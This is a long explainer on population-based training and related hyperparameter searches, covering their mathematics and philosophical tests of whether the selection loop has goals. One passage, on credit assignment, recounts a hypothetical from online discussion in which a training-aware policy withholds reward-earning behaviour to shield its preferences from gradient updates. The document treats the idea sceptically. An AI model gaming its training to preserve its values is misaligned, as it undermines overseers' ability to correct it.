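# Population-based training and evolutionary hyperparameter search as selection processes: do they have goals, and whose intentions do their results carry out?

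## How population-based training and related searches work

Population-based training (PBT) trains many neural networks in parallel and periodically replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind introduced it in 2017. It belongs to a family of techniques that choose the settings of a training procedure automatically, and much of its vocabulary, including "population", "fitness", "selection" and "mutation", comes from biological evolution. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applies PBT to language models trained with rewards for answers that a program can check.

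### Training, and the settings that training leaves alone

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training run starts from some set of weights, often random ones, and changes them in small steps to improve the network's outputs. Improving the outputs means lowering the loss, a mathematical measure of how wrong they are on the training data. In reinforcement learning, where the network acts in a game or a simulation, the aim is instead to raise a reward. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats.

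The learning rate controls how much gradient descent changes the network's weights at each step. Yu and Zhu (2020) note in their review, *Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, that a network converges slowly with a small learning rate and may not converge at all with a large one. The learning rate is the standard example of a hyperparameter, a setting of the training procedure that the procedure itself does not change. Other examples are the number of layers in the network, the number of examples used in each step, and the strength of a penalty on large weights.

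It would be convenient to hand the hyperparameters to gradient descent as well. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, show why this fails, and the penalty on large weights makes the point well. The penalty only ever adds to the training loss. Anyone who minimises that loss over the weights and the penalty strength together will therefore get the smallest penalty strength on offer, whatever the data. But the penalty was there to stop the model from fitting the quirks of its training examples. The settings need another yardstick, and the common choice is a validation score: the trained network's performance on data that training did not use. In symbols, if $A$ is the training procedure, $\mathcal{D}$ the training data, $\lambda$ the hyperparameters, $\mathcal{V}$ the validation data and $\mathcal{M}$ the measure of performance, the search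 looks for the $\lambda$ with the best value of

$$f(\lambda) = \mathcal{M}(A(\mathcal{D}, \lambda), \mathcal{V}).$$

(An honest estimate of the final network's quality takes a third set of data, the test set, because the search has by then adapted to the validation set.)

Computing a single value of $f$ can require an entire training run, which may take hours or days. There is usually no usable formula for $f$, its values can be noisy, and some of the settings are whole numbers or yes-or-no choices. Gradient descent on $f$ is therefore usually impractical, so people search by trial and error. Franceschi and colleagues note that an automatic search over the settings of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, raised its win rate in games against itself from 50% to 66.5%.

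Another difficulty led to PBT. The best learning rate early in training may be poor later, especially in reinforcement learning, where the network's own behaviour changes the data it learns from. Practitioners therefore want a schedule, with a value for each stage of training, but the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the number of stages. They usually settle for a constant value or a simple decay.

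### The algorithm of 2017

The method of Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, adjusts the schedule while training is under way. It has an inner loop, the ordinary training of each network, and a slower outer loop that compares the runs, copies some, discards others and alters settings. Each member of the population, or worker, carries its weights, its hyperparameters, its latest score and a step counter. Five functions do the work:

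1. `step` updates the weights once by gradient descent, under the worker's current hyperparameters.
2. `eval` computes the worker's fitness, the score by which the outer loop ranks runs. In the reinforcement-learning experiments this is the average reward over the last ten episodes, an episode being one play of the game from start to finish.
3. `ready` checks whether the worker has trained for long enough since its last turn in the outer loop. The number of inner-loop steps between two such turns is the interval. Jaderberg and colleagues set it at 1 to 10 million steps of play in reinforcement learning and at 2,000 gradient steps for machine translation.
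4. `exploit` compares the worker with others in the population and, if the worker is doing badly, overwrites its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better one.
5. `explore` alters the hyperparameters that have just arrived. It runs only if `exploit` changed the weights, so a worker that escapes replacement also keeps its settings.

Training then resumes, and at the end the program returns the weights with the highest score. The algorithm needs no central controller because workers save their scores and weights to shared storage and read one another's when their turn comes. The procedure therefore takes about as long as one training run, though it uses many machines.

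Jaderberg and colleagues give two versions of `exploit` for reinforcement learning. In the first, a worker picks another worker at random and compares their last ten episode rewards using Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. It copies the other worker only if that worker's average is higher and the difference passes the test. The second version, truncation selection, ranks the whole population, and each worker in the bottom 20% copies a random one from the top 20%. When all the workers are about equally good, the t-test usually prevents copying, but under truncation selection the bottom fifth still copy others, even if they ranked there only by chance.

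`explore` also has two versions. One multiplies each hyperparameter independently by 1.2 or 0.8. The other redraws it, with some probability, from the distribution that supplied the starting values. With the first version, an increase followed by a decrease leaves 96% of the original value, so if the two are equally likely, the typical setting drifts slightly downwards over many changes, even without selection. Xu and colleagues either multiply or divide by a random factor, which avoids this drift.

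It helps to follow one worker through two rounds. All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten workers are learning a game, with an interval of 5 million steps and truncation selection. Worker 7 has a learning rate of 0.0010. At the end of its first interval its last ten episodes average 12 points, which puts it ninth of ten and so in the bottom fifth. `exploit` draws one of the top two, say worker 3, which averages 31 points with a learning rate of 0.0004. Worker 7's own weights disappear. It receives worker 3's weights and learning rate, and `explore` multiplies the rate by 1.2, to 0.00048. (Under the t-test rule worker 7 might have drawn worker 5 instead, with an average of 14 points and widely scattered episodes. The test would probably have failed, and worker 7 would have carried on as it was.)

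Worker 7 now trains for another 5 million steps, starting from worker 3's weights, and averages 41 points, second of ten. `exploit` therefore leaves it unchanged, `explore` does not run, and the rate stays at 0.00048. Worker 2 has fallen to last place, and `exploit` randomly selects worker 7 to replace it. Worker 2 copies worker 7's weights and rate, and this time `explore` multiplies the rate by 0.8, giving 0.000384. Worker 2's lineage, the chain of copies and updates that produced its current weights, now runs from worker 3's random start through worker 7, and nothing worker 2 had learned itself remains.

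We can't tell from the 41 points whether 0.00048 was a better learning rate than 0.0004. Worker 7 may have had a lucky stretch, or worker 3's weights may have been about to improve under any reasonable rate. The outer loop scores a worker's weights and settings together and copies them together.

Later versions keep this basic procedure but change the rules for who copies whom. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, replace the bottom quarter of workers with clones from the top quarter. Isaac Sim's *Population Based Training* documents a version for robot learning in which a worker counts as a leader or an underperformer only if its score is far enough from the population average. An underperformer with no leader to copy just has its settings altered. In the version by Xu and colleagues, a worker slightly behind the best peer also has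 only its settings altered, while one far behind copies a donor's weights, mixes the donor's settings with its own, and then alters the result. They compare workers at equal computing time, because a worker that has used more of it would otherwise look better. The simplified model of Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, differs most from the original, since any worker may be overwritten, good or bad, and a worker's chance of being copied grows exponentially with its fitness.

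### What the copies inherit, and what the score measures

The most consequential feature of PBT is that it copies weights along with settings, so a copy starts from where its source had got to instead of learning everything again. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026), which applies the same scheme to populations of simulated ecosystems, calls this "Lamarckian", after the old theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life, and contrasts it with descendants that restart from random values. Xu and colleagues even copy the optimizer state, the running averages that many versions of gradient descent keep from step to step. Whatever the outer loop selects for can therefore accumulate in the network itself over successive rounds. The final network is in general the product of a sequence of settings, and no single worker need have gone through the whole sequence.

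The score used for copying need not be the quantity that gradient descent improves, because gradient descent needs a loss with usable slopes, while `eval` only has to return a number. Jaderberg and colleagues say the two functions can differ, "although they ought to be correlated". In their translation experiment, gradient descent works on an ordinary training loss, while the outer loop ranks workers by BLEU, which measures how far a translation overlaps with human reference translations and usually cannot serve as a training loss. In Xu and colleagues' method, the inner loop uses the reward for each sampled answer, and the copying is based on a score on separate validation problems. Isaac Sim's sample configuration ranks robot controllers by a count of consecutive successes.

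Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the gap with a toy problem small enough to check by hand. The quantity that matters is

$$Q = 1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2),$$

but the gradient comes only from a stand-in,

$$\hat{Q} = 1.2 - (h_0\theta_0^2 + h_1\theta_1^2),$$

where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are the weights, both starting at 0.9, and $h_0$ and $h_1$ are hyperparameters. One worker has $h = (1, 0)$. Its gradient shrinks $\theta_0$ towards zero and never touches $\theta_1$, so it gets stuck at $Q = 1.2 - 0.81 = 0.39$. The other has $h = (0, 1)$ and gets stuck at the same value from the other side. If instead the weaker worker copies the stronger one's solution every four steps and then slightly perturbs its direction of update, the pair reaches the true optimum. Neither worker ever had the gradient of $Q$. Reading off its value now and then was enough.

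### Neighbouring methods

Several older searches also train many networks and keep the good ones, but they differ from PBT mainly in what they carry over. Random search trains each network under independently drawn settings. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores obtained so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. Successive halving trains all candidates equally, discards the worse half, and repeats until one is left. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applies this method to hyperparameters. Evolutionary hyperparameter search creates new settings from those that scored well. One well-known version, CMA-ES, draws each generation of settings from a bell-shaped distribution and re-centres it on a weighted average of the best. Although the "ES" in CMA-ES stands for "evolution strategy", the table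 uses that term only for methods that perturb the network's weights themselves, score the variants, and move the weights towards those that scored well.

| Method | What varies | What the method copies or carries over | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Settings, drawn once per run | Nothing | Every run except the best |
| Bayesian optimisation | Settings, chosen in the light of earlier scores | The record of settings and scores; each new network trains from scratch | The weights of all but the best run |
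| Successive halving | Settings, fixed at the start of each run | Nothing between runs; survivors continue their own training | The worse half of the runs in each round |
| Evolutionary hyperparameter search | Settings, by mutation and recombination | Well-scoring settings; new networks ordinarily train from scratch | Poorly scoring settings, and the weights trained under them |
| PBT | Settings, during training; gradient descent changes the weights | Weights and usually settings, from strong runs to weak ones | The weights and settings of weak runs |
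| Evolution strategies | Weights, by random perturbation | No single variant; the scores of all variants shape one update of shared weights | The individual variants, after each update |

Successive halving is the method most similar to PBT, since both compare networks that are only partly trained. But halving only removes runs, and each survivor keeps its original settings, whereas PBT replaces each removed run with a descendant of a stronger one. Random search is the least similar. Doulazmi and colleagues point out that PBT comes to resemble random search as the interval between selection steps grows, and a PBT run with no selection steps is random search.

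It is easy to describe PBT as if it had purposes. Jaderberg and colleagues write that `exploit` can "decide whether the worker should abandon the current solution". In the program, `exploit` compares numbers and sometimes copies a file. It is harder than the wording suggests to tell whether the loop as a whole still pursues anything of its own, beyond what gradient descent is already doing inside each run. A separate question is whether the people who start the loop intend its results. They choose the score, the interval and the range of settings, but nobody specifies the schedule and network that the loop produces. In the translation experiment, one schedule controlled dropout, the share of a network's units that training switches off at random. Dropout rose almost tenfold, fell back to its starting value and slowly climbed again, a pattern that Jaderberg and colleagues say goes beyond the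 schedules human experts consider.

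## What copying and culling add to gradient descent: the mathematics

### The two workers, step by step

The toy problem of Jaderberg and colleagues shows what copying contributes. Each of two workers can shrink only one weight, and on its own gets stuck at a true score, $Q$, of 0.39. Worker A shrinks $\theta_0$ and worker B shrinks $\theta_1$. Both start with a $Q$ of −0.42. If the learning rate is 0.05, each step multiplies the weight being shrunk by 0.9, so four steps take it from 0.9 to 0.59.

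Now let the weaker worker copy the stronger one's weights every four steps, and let each worker keep its own direction of update:

| Step | A's weights | A's score | B's weights | B's score | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90, 0.90 | −0.42 | 0.90, 0.90 | −0.42 | Both train |
| 4 | 0.59, 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.90, 0.59 | 0.04 | Tie; B copies A |
| 8 | 0.39, 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.59, 0.59 | 0.50 | A copies B |
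| 12 | 0.39, 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.59, 0.39 | 0.70 | Tie; B copies A |
| 16 | 0.25, 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.39, 0.39 | 0.90 | A copies B |

Because the problem is symmetrical, the scores tie at every other round, and an arbitrary rule has to decide which worker copies the other. Here B copies each time. By step 8 worker B has passed 0.39, the most that either could reach alone. The pattern then repeats, with both weights of the better worker multiplied by 0.656 every eight steps. The score reaches 1.14 at step 32 and approaches 1.2 from there.

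The table depends on B keeping its own direction when it copies A's weights. If B also copied A's direction and left it unaltered, the two workers would be identical, both would keep shrinking $\theta_0$, and the pair would stop at 0.39. Jaderberg and colleagues do not say outright whether the copying worker keeps its direction. But they also ran the example without perturbing the direction, and found that copying alone gives most of the improvement. That could only happen if the worker keeps its direction, so the toy example differs from the full algorithm, which copies settings as well.

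*Visualizing Population Based Training (PBT) Hyperparameter Optimization*, a tutorial for Ray, a software library that runs such searches, shows what happens when workers copy settings as well as weights. It multiplies $\theta_0^2$ by three quarters, which removes the ties. At the first round, the worker that could shrink only $\theta_1$ was ahead, and the other worker copied its weights and settings. `explore` multiplied the copied setting for $\theta_0$ by 1.2, but that setting was zero, and multiplication alone could never have changed it. For the next four steps, neither worker could shrink $\theta_0$. At the second round, `explore` by chance redrew the setting from its starting range and got 0.917, and the worker that received it took the lead. After 100 steps, both scored 1.1999.

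In both versions the population reaches a point that neither starting gradient leads to. This is a real addition to gradient descent, though the example is favorable because A's steps never undo any of B's progress.

Borghi and colleagues simulated a harder case. They used the same true score, but gave each of 100 workers a loss whose minimum was set by a hyperparameter, usually in the wrong place. After each round of copying, the population's typical fitness jumped towards the optimum. It then declined until the next round, even as the loss kept improving, because gradient descent was moving the weights towards the wrong targets set by the newly mutated hyperparameters.

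### Separating selection from everything else

Evolutionary biology has an exact way to split a change in a population into the part due to selection and the rest. George Price published it in 1970. Jaderberg and colleagues do not use it, but it applies to any process in which some members leave more copies than others. Let $z$ be any number that we can measure on a worker, such as its learning rate. Let $w$ be the worker's relative fitness, which in this equation means the number of workers that carry on from it after a round, divided by the average number. (The score decides who gets copied, but $w$ counts the copies.) The average of $z$ then changes by

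$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

The covariance is positive if workers with a high $z$ leave more copies than workers with a low $z$. The second term, transmission, measures any change in $z$ between a worker and its continuations.

Take five workers with learning rates $z$ of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, in units of 0.0001. The average is 6. The worker at 4 has the best score and the worker at 10 the worst, so under truncation selection the worker at 10 copies the worker at 4. The relative fitnesses $w$ are therefore 1, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The average of $w$ times $z$ is $(2 + 8 + 6 + 8 + 0)/5 = 4.8$, so the covariance is $4.8 - 6 = -1.2$. `explore` then multiplies the copied rate by 1.2, from 4 to 4.8, which raises the average by $0.8/5 = 0.16$. The new rates are 2, 4, 4.8, 6 and 8, and their average is $6 - 1.2 + 0.16 = 4.96$.

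This is true by arithmetic, whatever the reason for the winner's score. If the worker at 4 had won because of lucky starting weights and its learning rate had made no difference, the covariance would still be −1.2. So a falling average learning rate is not by itself evidence that lower rates were better.

The same caution applies to family trees. In the two runs for which Jaderberg and colleagues drew the full tree, every final worker descended from a single initial one. They point out that each copy has only one source, so the number of initial workers with surviving descendants can never rise. It would eventually fall to one even if the scores were random.

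Because $z$ can be anything, it can be a weight, and then the transmission term contains gradient descent. Between steps 4 and 8 of the toy example, the average $\theta_0$ falls from 0.745 to 0.489. Copying A over B accounts for 0.155 of that fall, before either worker takes another step, and A's gradient steps account for the other 0.102. The same copying is harmful for $\theta_1$, raising the average by 0.155 because it erases B's progress, and B's next four steps only reverse that increase. The round is still useful because it leaves one network with both improvements.

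### A theory of fast training and slow selection

Price's equation describes a round that has already happened. Predicting where a population will go also requires knowing how settings affect fitness, which depends on the weights as well. Borghi and colleagues address this by assuming that training is much faster than selection.

In the paper's model, each worker's weights $\theta$ follow gradient descent on a loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta, h)$ plus random noise, with the settings $h$ fixed between copies. More slowly, on average once per unit of time, each worker is replaced by a copy of a worker chosen from the population with probability proportional to $e^{\mathcal{F}}$, where $\mathcal{F}$ is the fitness. The copied settings then change randomly by a typical size $\sigma$. The paper proves that, as the population grows and the rounds become more frequent, the random behaviour of individual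 workers averages out and a single equation governs the distribution of weights and settings.

They then let training become faster and faster relative to copying. In the limit, the weights under each setting settle into a fixed distribution $\mu(\theta \mid h)$ before selection acts again. For the simplest kind of noise this distribution is proportional to $e^{-\beta \mathcal{L}(\theta, h)}$, where $\beta$ is large when the noise is small, so most of the networks have a low loss. A setting no longer has one score, because it produces a spread of networks. Selection responds to what Borghi and colleagues call its effective fitness:

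$$\overline{\mathcal{F}}(h) = \log \int e^{\mathcal{F}(\theta, h)}\, \mu(\theta \mid h)\, d\theta.$$

A setting's effective fitness can be higher than its average score. In an invented example, every network trained under setting X scores 2, while under setting Y half score 0 and half score 3. The averages are 2 and 1.5, but the effective fitness of Y is $\log\big((1 + e^3)/2\big)$, about 2.36, against 2 for X. Y spreads because its good networks are copied so often, and once it has taken over, the average network is worse than before. Under this copying rule, selection can therefore favour erratic settings that an experimenter who cared about the typical network would reject. This advantage shrinks as the scores within a setting become less variable. Borghi and colleagues show that if each setting has a unique best network, and some further conditions hold, the effective fitness approaches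 that network's score, with an error that falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\beta}$.

They also tested a practical consequence on 500 networks learning to balance a pole on a cart. Ranking each network by its average reward over a longer run of recent episodes gave steadier scores and faster convergence. (A plain average of this kind should also take away some of the premium on erratic settings.)

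If selection is weak and the nudges are small, the density $\rho(h)$ of workers at each setting follows the replicator-mutator equation, which biologists already used for evolving populations:

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} = \rho\,\big(\overline{\mathcal{F}}(h) - \langle \overline{\mathcal{F}} \rangle\big) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\Delta\rho.$$

The first term makes settings more common if their effective fitness is above the population's average, $\langle \overline{\mathcal{F}} \rangle$, and rarer if it is below. The second term, in which $\Delta$ is the sum of second derivatives, spreads the settings out, as heat spreads through metal. Because the nudges are as likely to go up as down, only selection changes the average setting, and the change is exactly the covariance term in Price's equation.

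Borghi and colleagues prove that the average setting comes as close as one likes to the best setting, $h^*$, if several conditions hold. The effective fitness must be continuous and have $h^*$ as its only maximum. Far from $h^*$, it must fall off roughly as the square of the distance, and near $h^*$, a setting that scores almost as well must also lie close by. The initial population must have some density around $h^*$. Selection must also be strong enough, which means that the factor $\alpha$ multiplying the fitness before the exponential must be large enough. The squared distance between the average setting and $h^*$ then shrinks like $e^{-t}$, down to a chosen tolerance. Going from a squared distance of 1 to a tolerance of 0.01 takes a time of $\log 200$, about 5.3, or about five replacements per worker.

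However, the required $\alpha$ depends on the starting population, and the bound gets worse when few workers start near $h^*$. The theorem also assumes an infinite population. With 45 workers, there may be none near $h^*$ to copy, and very strong selection would fill the population with descendants of whichever worker was ahead when selection happened.

A more important limit for PBT lies in the assumption that makes the mathematics tractable. If the weights settle completely between rounds, they depend only on the current settings. A worker that inherits excellent weights and a worker that starts from random numbers become statistically indistinguishable before anyone compares them, so the copying of weights has no lasting effect. Borghi and colleagues even use this to save computing time. Their reduced algorithm skips the training and draws each network's weights directly from the settled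 distribution. The replicator-mutator equation and the convergence theorem therefore cover selection on settings. They do not cover selection on weights, which is what distinguishes PBT from most of its neighbours. (The equation they start from does keep weights and settings together, but the theorem about reaching $h^*$ belongs to the reduced one.)

One of their own simulations shows what the reduction leaves out. They trained 100,000 workers on a function with four equally good solutions. Gradient descent took each worker into a nearby valley, copying moved some workers between valleys, and the population eventually gathered around one solution. Since all four have the same true score, something else, such as where the workers started, must have helped determine which one. Such history can affect the result only while the weights still carry traces of it. Borghi and colleagues list finite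 populations and training that never settles among the problems still to solve.

### How much selection can steer

Even without a theory of inherited weights, we can estimate how much guidance the copying provides. The estimate below is arithmetic on the 2017 settings, not a result from Jaderberg and colleagues.

The mathematical models of copying and culling come from biology. In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, Watkins treats breeding as a channel through which selection sends information into the genome, and takes the channel's capacity as a limit on how complex an adaptation can become. A forum essay, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, gives a simple version for mammals. If half of all offspring die, the gene pool can gain at most one bit per generation, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

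The measure used here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog derivation, also uses for selection per generation. It averages, over the new population, the logarithm of each worker's new share divided by its old share. Under truncation selection the top fifth double their share, the middle three fifths keep theirs, and the bottom fifth vanish. After the round the doubled workers and their copies make up 40% of the population, so the shift is

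$$0.4 \times \log_2 2 + 0.6 \times \log_2 1 = 0.4 \text{ bits}.$$

The 2017 image-generation run trained 45 workers for a million steps, with a round every 5,000 steps. That makes 200 rounds and a rough ceiling of 80 bits.

The figure assumes that the copies are spread evenly across the top fifth, that luck plays no part in the ranking, and that the contributions of successive rounds add up. The last assumption can make the figure too low, because a lineage that finished in the top fifth every round would double each time, gaining one bit per round and 200 bits over the run. Other facts make the figure too high. Noise in the scores wastes part of each round, and Jaderberg and colleagues report that the scores and learning rates in this run stayed roughly constant through the second half of training. A fair estimate seems to be between a few dozen bits and 200.

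The run tuned two learning rates, and `explore` either doubled or halved each of them. Each of these choices takes one bit, so 80 bits can specify forty changes to both rates, but specifying the weights of a network would take far more.

Gradient descent works on a different scale, because every update gives every weight its own direction and size of change. Each worker in this run consisted of two networks, a generator that produced images and a discriminator that learned to tell them from real ones. Between two rounds, the discriminator received 25,000 updates and the generator 5,000. Counting weights isn't a sound way to convert these updates into bits, since each update comes from a batch of only 128 examples and the changes to different weights are far from independent, but the imbalance with selection is still large. Evolution strategies narrow it by pooling the scores of many perturbed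 networks into one estimated direction, though they then follow a smoothed version of the fitness.

A few bits of selection can still have a large effect. Choosing between two trained networks takes one bit, even if they differ in millions of weights and behave completely differently. In the toy example, a handful of such choices made the difference between 0.39 and nearly 1.2. The number of bits limits how finely the outer loop can specify a result, so gradient descent has to produce the detailed alternatives that selection picks among.

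### Credit to whole policies and credit to parts

The two loops also differ in what they reward. When a worker does well, `exploit` copies all of it, including its faults. In the toy problem, B received A's improved $\theta_0$ together with A's untouched $\theta_1$. Jaderberg and colleagues observe that when one worker explores its environment well by luck, copying soon spreads the benefit to the others.

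A gradient update assigns credit more narrowly. In reinforcement learning the network computes a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods for training a policy directly from reward, changes the weights after an episode by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $R$ the episode's total reward, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ the probability that the policy gave to the action $a_t$ it took in situation $s_t$. With a positive reward, the actions taken become more likely in those situations. Each weight moves according to its influence on them, and a weight that had no influence stays put. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about this family of methods, argues from such updates that reward strengthens the computations that led to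 it, and that the trained policy need not aim at reward at all.

People discussing the essay online concluded from it that selection among whole policies in a population favours those that maximise reward, whereas gradient updates leave room for policies that forgo some of it. Suppose a policy already prefers raspberries to blueberries, can earn reward for gathering either, and understands how its training works. If training only copies whole policies, the policy should gather both, because more reward means more copies, each with the same preference for raspberries. If training reinforces particular computations, reward for blueberries strengthens blueberry-gathering and may displace that preference. The policy would then protect its preference by earning reward from raspberries only, even if it earned less in total.

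The argument works only if the policy knows what kind of update will follow and cares about its own future preferences. Nothing suggests that the networks of 2017 could do either. Experiments on myopic learners, which are trained to improve only their present reward, test whether selection changes behaviour without assuming that the learners have these abilities. One participant half-jokingly proposed a test in which the trainers label some episodes for copying and others for gradient updates, then check whether the policy gets more reward in the episodes labelled for copying, but gave no results.

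It is also unclear which computation a reward would reinforce. If the policy gathers blueberries as a means to more raspberries later, the update may strengthen that whole line of reasoning, including the preference for raspberries, and the policy then has reason to behave the same way under both kinds of training. The contrast between wholes and parts is also less sharp than the argument requires. REINFORCE weights every action in an episode by the same total reward, so a useless action in a good episode gets as much credit as a useful one, and the difference between them shows up only when averaged over many episodes.

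PBT poses a further difficulty because it keeps training policies by gradient descent between rounds of selection. A policy that gathered blueberries in order to be copied would receive updates that reinforced gathering blueberries, and the preference it was trying to pass on might not last until the next round.

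## Whether the loop has a goal: the philosophical arguments

A policy that gathered only raspberries, to protect its preference for them, would clearly have a goal, but it is less clear whether the loop that copies policies has one. Here, a system is goal-directed if it reaches an outcome because its behaviour adjusts to bring that outcome about. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests for this. Nobody devised the tests for PBT, so the verdicts below come from applying them to the 2017 algorithm.

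The answer depends on what counts as "the loop". The narrowest candidate is the copying rule, which consists of `exploit` and `explore`. A broader candidate is the whole population, which adds the workers, their gradient descent and the scoring function, `eval`. An even broader one adds the developers, who wrote the scoring function and can stop the run.

### Recovery after damage

Philosophers of biology often look for persistence and plasticity as signs that a system has a goal. A system is persistent if it returns to its course after a disturbance, and plastic if it reaches the same end from different starting points. Alex Flint's 2020 account of optimising systems is close to this. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) quotes his description of such a system as a part of the universe that "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations".

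Suppose ten workers are learning a game under truncation selection, and a disk error replaces worker 6's weights with random numbers. Its average score falls from 35 points to 1. At its next turn in the outer loop, worker 6 ranks last, so `exploit` overwrites the random numbers with the weights of one of the top two workers. Gradient descent alone would have had to retrain worker 6 from scratch, so the quick recovery comes from the outer loop. But the loop doesn't restore whatever was distinctive about worker 6's old weights, and if the error had struck all ten workers at once, there would have been no good weights to copy.

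The population is worse at recovering from a bad start. If every worker begins with a learning rate ten times too low, and `explore` can only multiply it by 1.2 or 0.8, a lineage needs at least thirteen increases to correct it.

Now suppose the error is in the scoring function instead and reverses its sign, so that the best player gets the lowest score. `exploit` overwrites the two best workers with copies of the two worst. Gradient descent still uses the correct reward and keeps improving each network between rounds, but the outer loop then discards the networks that have improved most. Over many rounds it favours settings that make learning slow or harmful. The reported scores don't reveal the error, because each round of copying still raises their average.

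Whether the population passes the test therefore depends on what we take its target to be. The copying stayed on course if the target is a high reported score, but if the target is good play, it went off course at once and nothing in the outer loop corrected it. Similarly, a thermostat with a faulty thermometer steadily holds the room at the wrong temperature. Developers who watch a few games will see that the players are terrible and repair the scoring function, so the system that includes the developers can recover from both kinds of damage.

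Kenton and colleagues object that Flint's account leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. The objection applies to PBT. When the loop repairs worker 6, we could describe the copying rule as an agent acting on the networks, or the whole population as one system restoring itself.

### Whether it helps to assume a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more relaxed standard, the intentional stance. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, quotes his method, which is to treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. If the predictions are useful, Dennett is willing to call the object an agent, even if it is a thermostat.

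The intentional stance adds little to our understanding of the copying rule. "It wants high scores, so it will copy a high scorer" is correct, but we can get the same prediction more exactly by reading `exploit`. Kenton and colleagues raise a similar problem for a related formal test, which checks whether assuming an objective lets us describe a system's behaviour more briefly. If the system can only do a few things, the description is already too short for an objective to shorten it.

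The whole population is harder to predict from its code. In the 2017 image-generation run, nobody could have worked out in advance which worker would copy which. Someone who assumed that the population "wanted" a high score could still have predicted that scores would tend to rise and that a different scoring function would lead to different settings.

The prediction fails if we assume that the population's goal is the best final network. Suppose that worker 1 averages 20 points now and would reach 90 by the end of training, while worker 4 averages 30 and would get stuck at 50. An agent that wanted the best final network, and even suspected this, would keep worker 1. `exploit` uses only recent scores, so worker 1 loses its weights if it is in the bottom fifth. The stance works for PBT if the goal is a high score at the next comparison.

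### Changing the consequences

Kenton and colleagues want a stricter test, because behaviour can serve a goal by accident. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. If it goes right, it finds the cheese with probability

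$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. If the experimenters now put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this goes left. The switch is evidence that it had been going right because that led to cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. They generally don't count the finished policy as one, because its weights no longer change.

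This verdict seems to settle whether PBT has a goal, since PBT contains reinforcement learning, but it may reflect only the gradient descent inside PBT. We can find out what the outer loop adds by changing the score used for selection without altering any gradient.

The toy problem of Jaderberg and colleagues, in which worker A can shrink only $\theta_0$ and worker B only $\theta_1$, is small enough for this. Let the new score be

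$$Q' = 1.2 - \big(\theta_0^2 + (\theta_1 - 0.9)^2\big),$$

which is highest when $\theta_0$ is zero and $\theta_1$ stays at its starting value of 0.9. The copying works as before, with a round every four steps. After four steps A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.29, so B copies A. After eight steps A scores 1.05 and B scores 0.76, so B copies A again. A is ahead at every round, B's changes to $\theta_1$ never last, and A's score approaches 1.2.

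Under the original score, the same gradients and copying rule took the pair to zero on both weights. Only the pattern of copying has changed, and it has changed in the way the new score requires. By this test, the population adapts in a way that gradient descent cannot account for.

The copying rule itself does not adapt. If a fault in the file transfer scrambled every copied network, copying would do only harm, but `exploit` would keep doing it. The bottom two workers would receive scrambled weights and, if one interval were too short for them to catch up, finish last and receive scrambled weights again. The other eight would continue under their original settings, as in a random search. The developers would have to notice and fix the fault, just as a designer has to adapt the thermostat.

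### Searching against a written objective

Another definition depends on a system's mechanism rather than its behaviour. It comes from research on learned optimisation, which studies whether training can produce a network that itself runs a search. Under this definition, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, and people optimised it for that job, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no search.

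PBT passes this test easily, because `eval` is a function in the program and the workers are a list of candidates. With a brain or an evolving species, researchers would have to argue about where the objective is. The population with the reversed score also passes, since it searches just as thoroughly for bad players.

However, random search also counts as an optimiser in this sense, even though its later draws don't depend on the results of earlier ones. If goal-directedness requires behaviour that adjusts, then being such an optimiser is not enough to be goal-directed.

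### Selection or control

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* argues that the definition covers only one of two things people call optimisation. A selection process tries out explicit options, gets feedback on each and outputs one. Earlier tries do not affect how good an option is, and only the final output matters. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets one path through the world. The missile cannot undo a turn, and each turn affects which turns are possible next.

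PBT looks like selection at first. It scores each of a set of explicit options and returns the best network at the end. It doesn't matter if the networks are poor halfway through.

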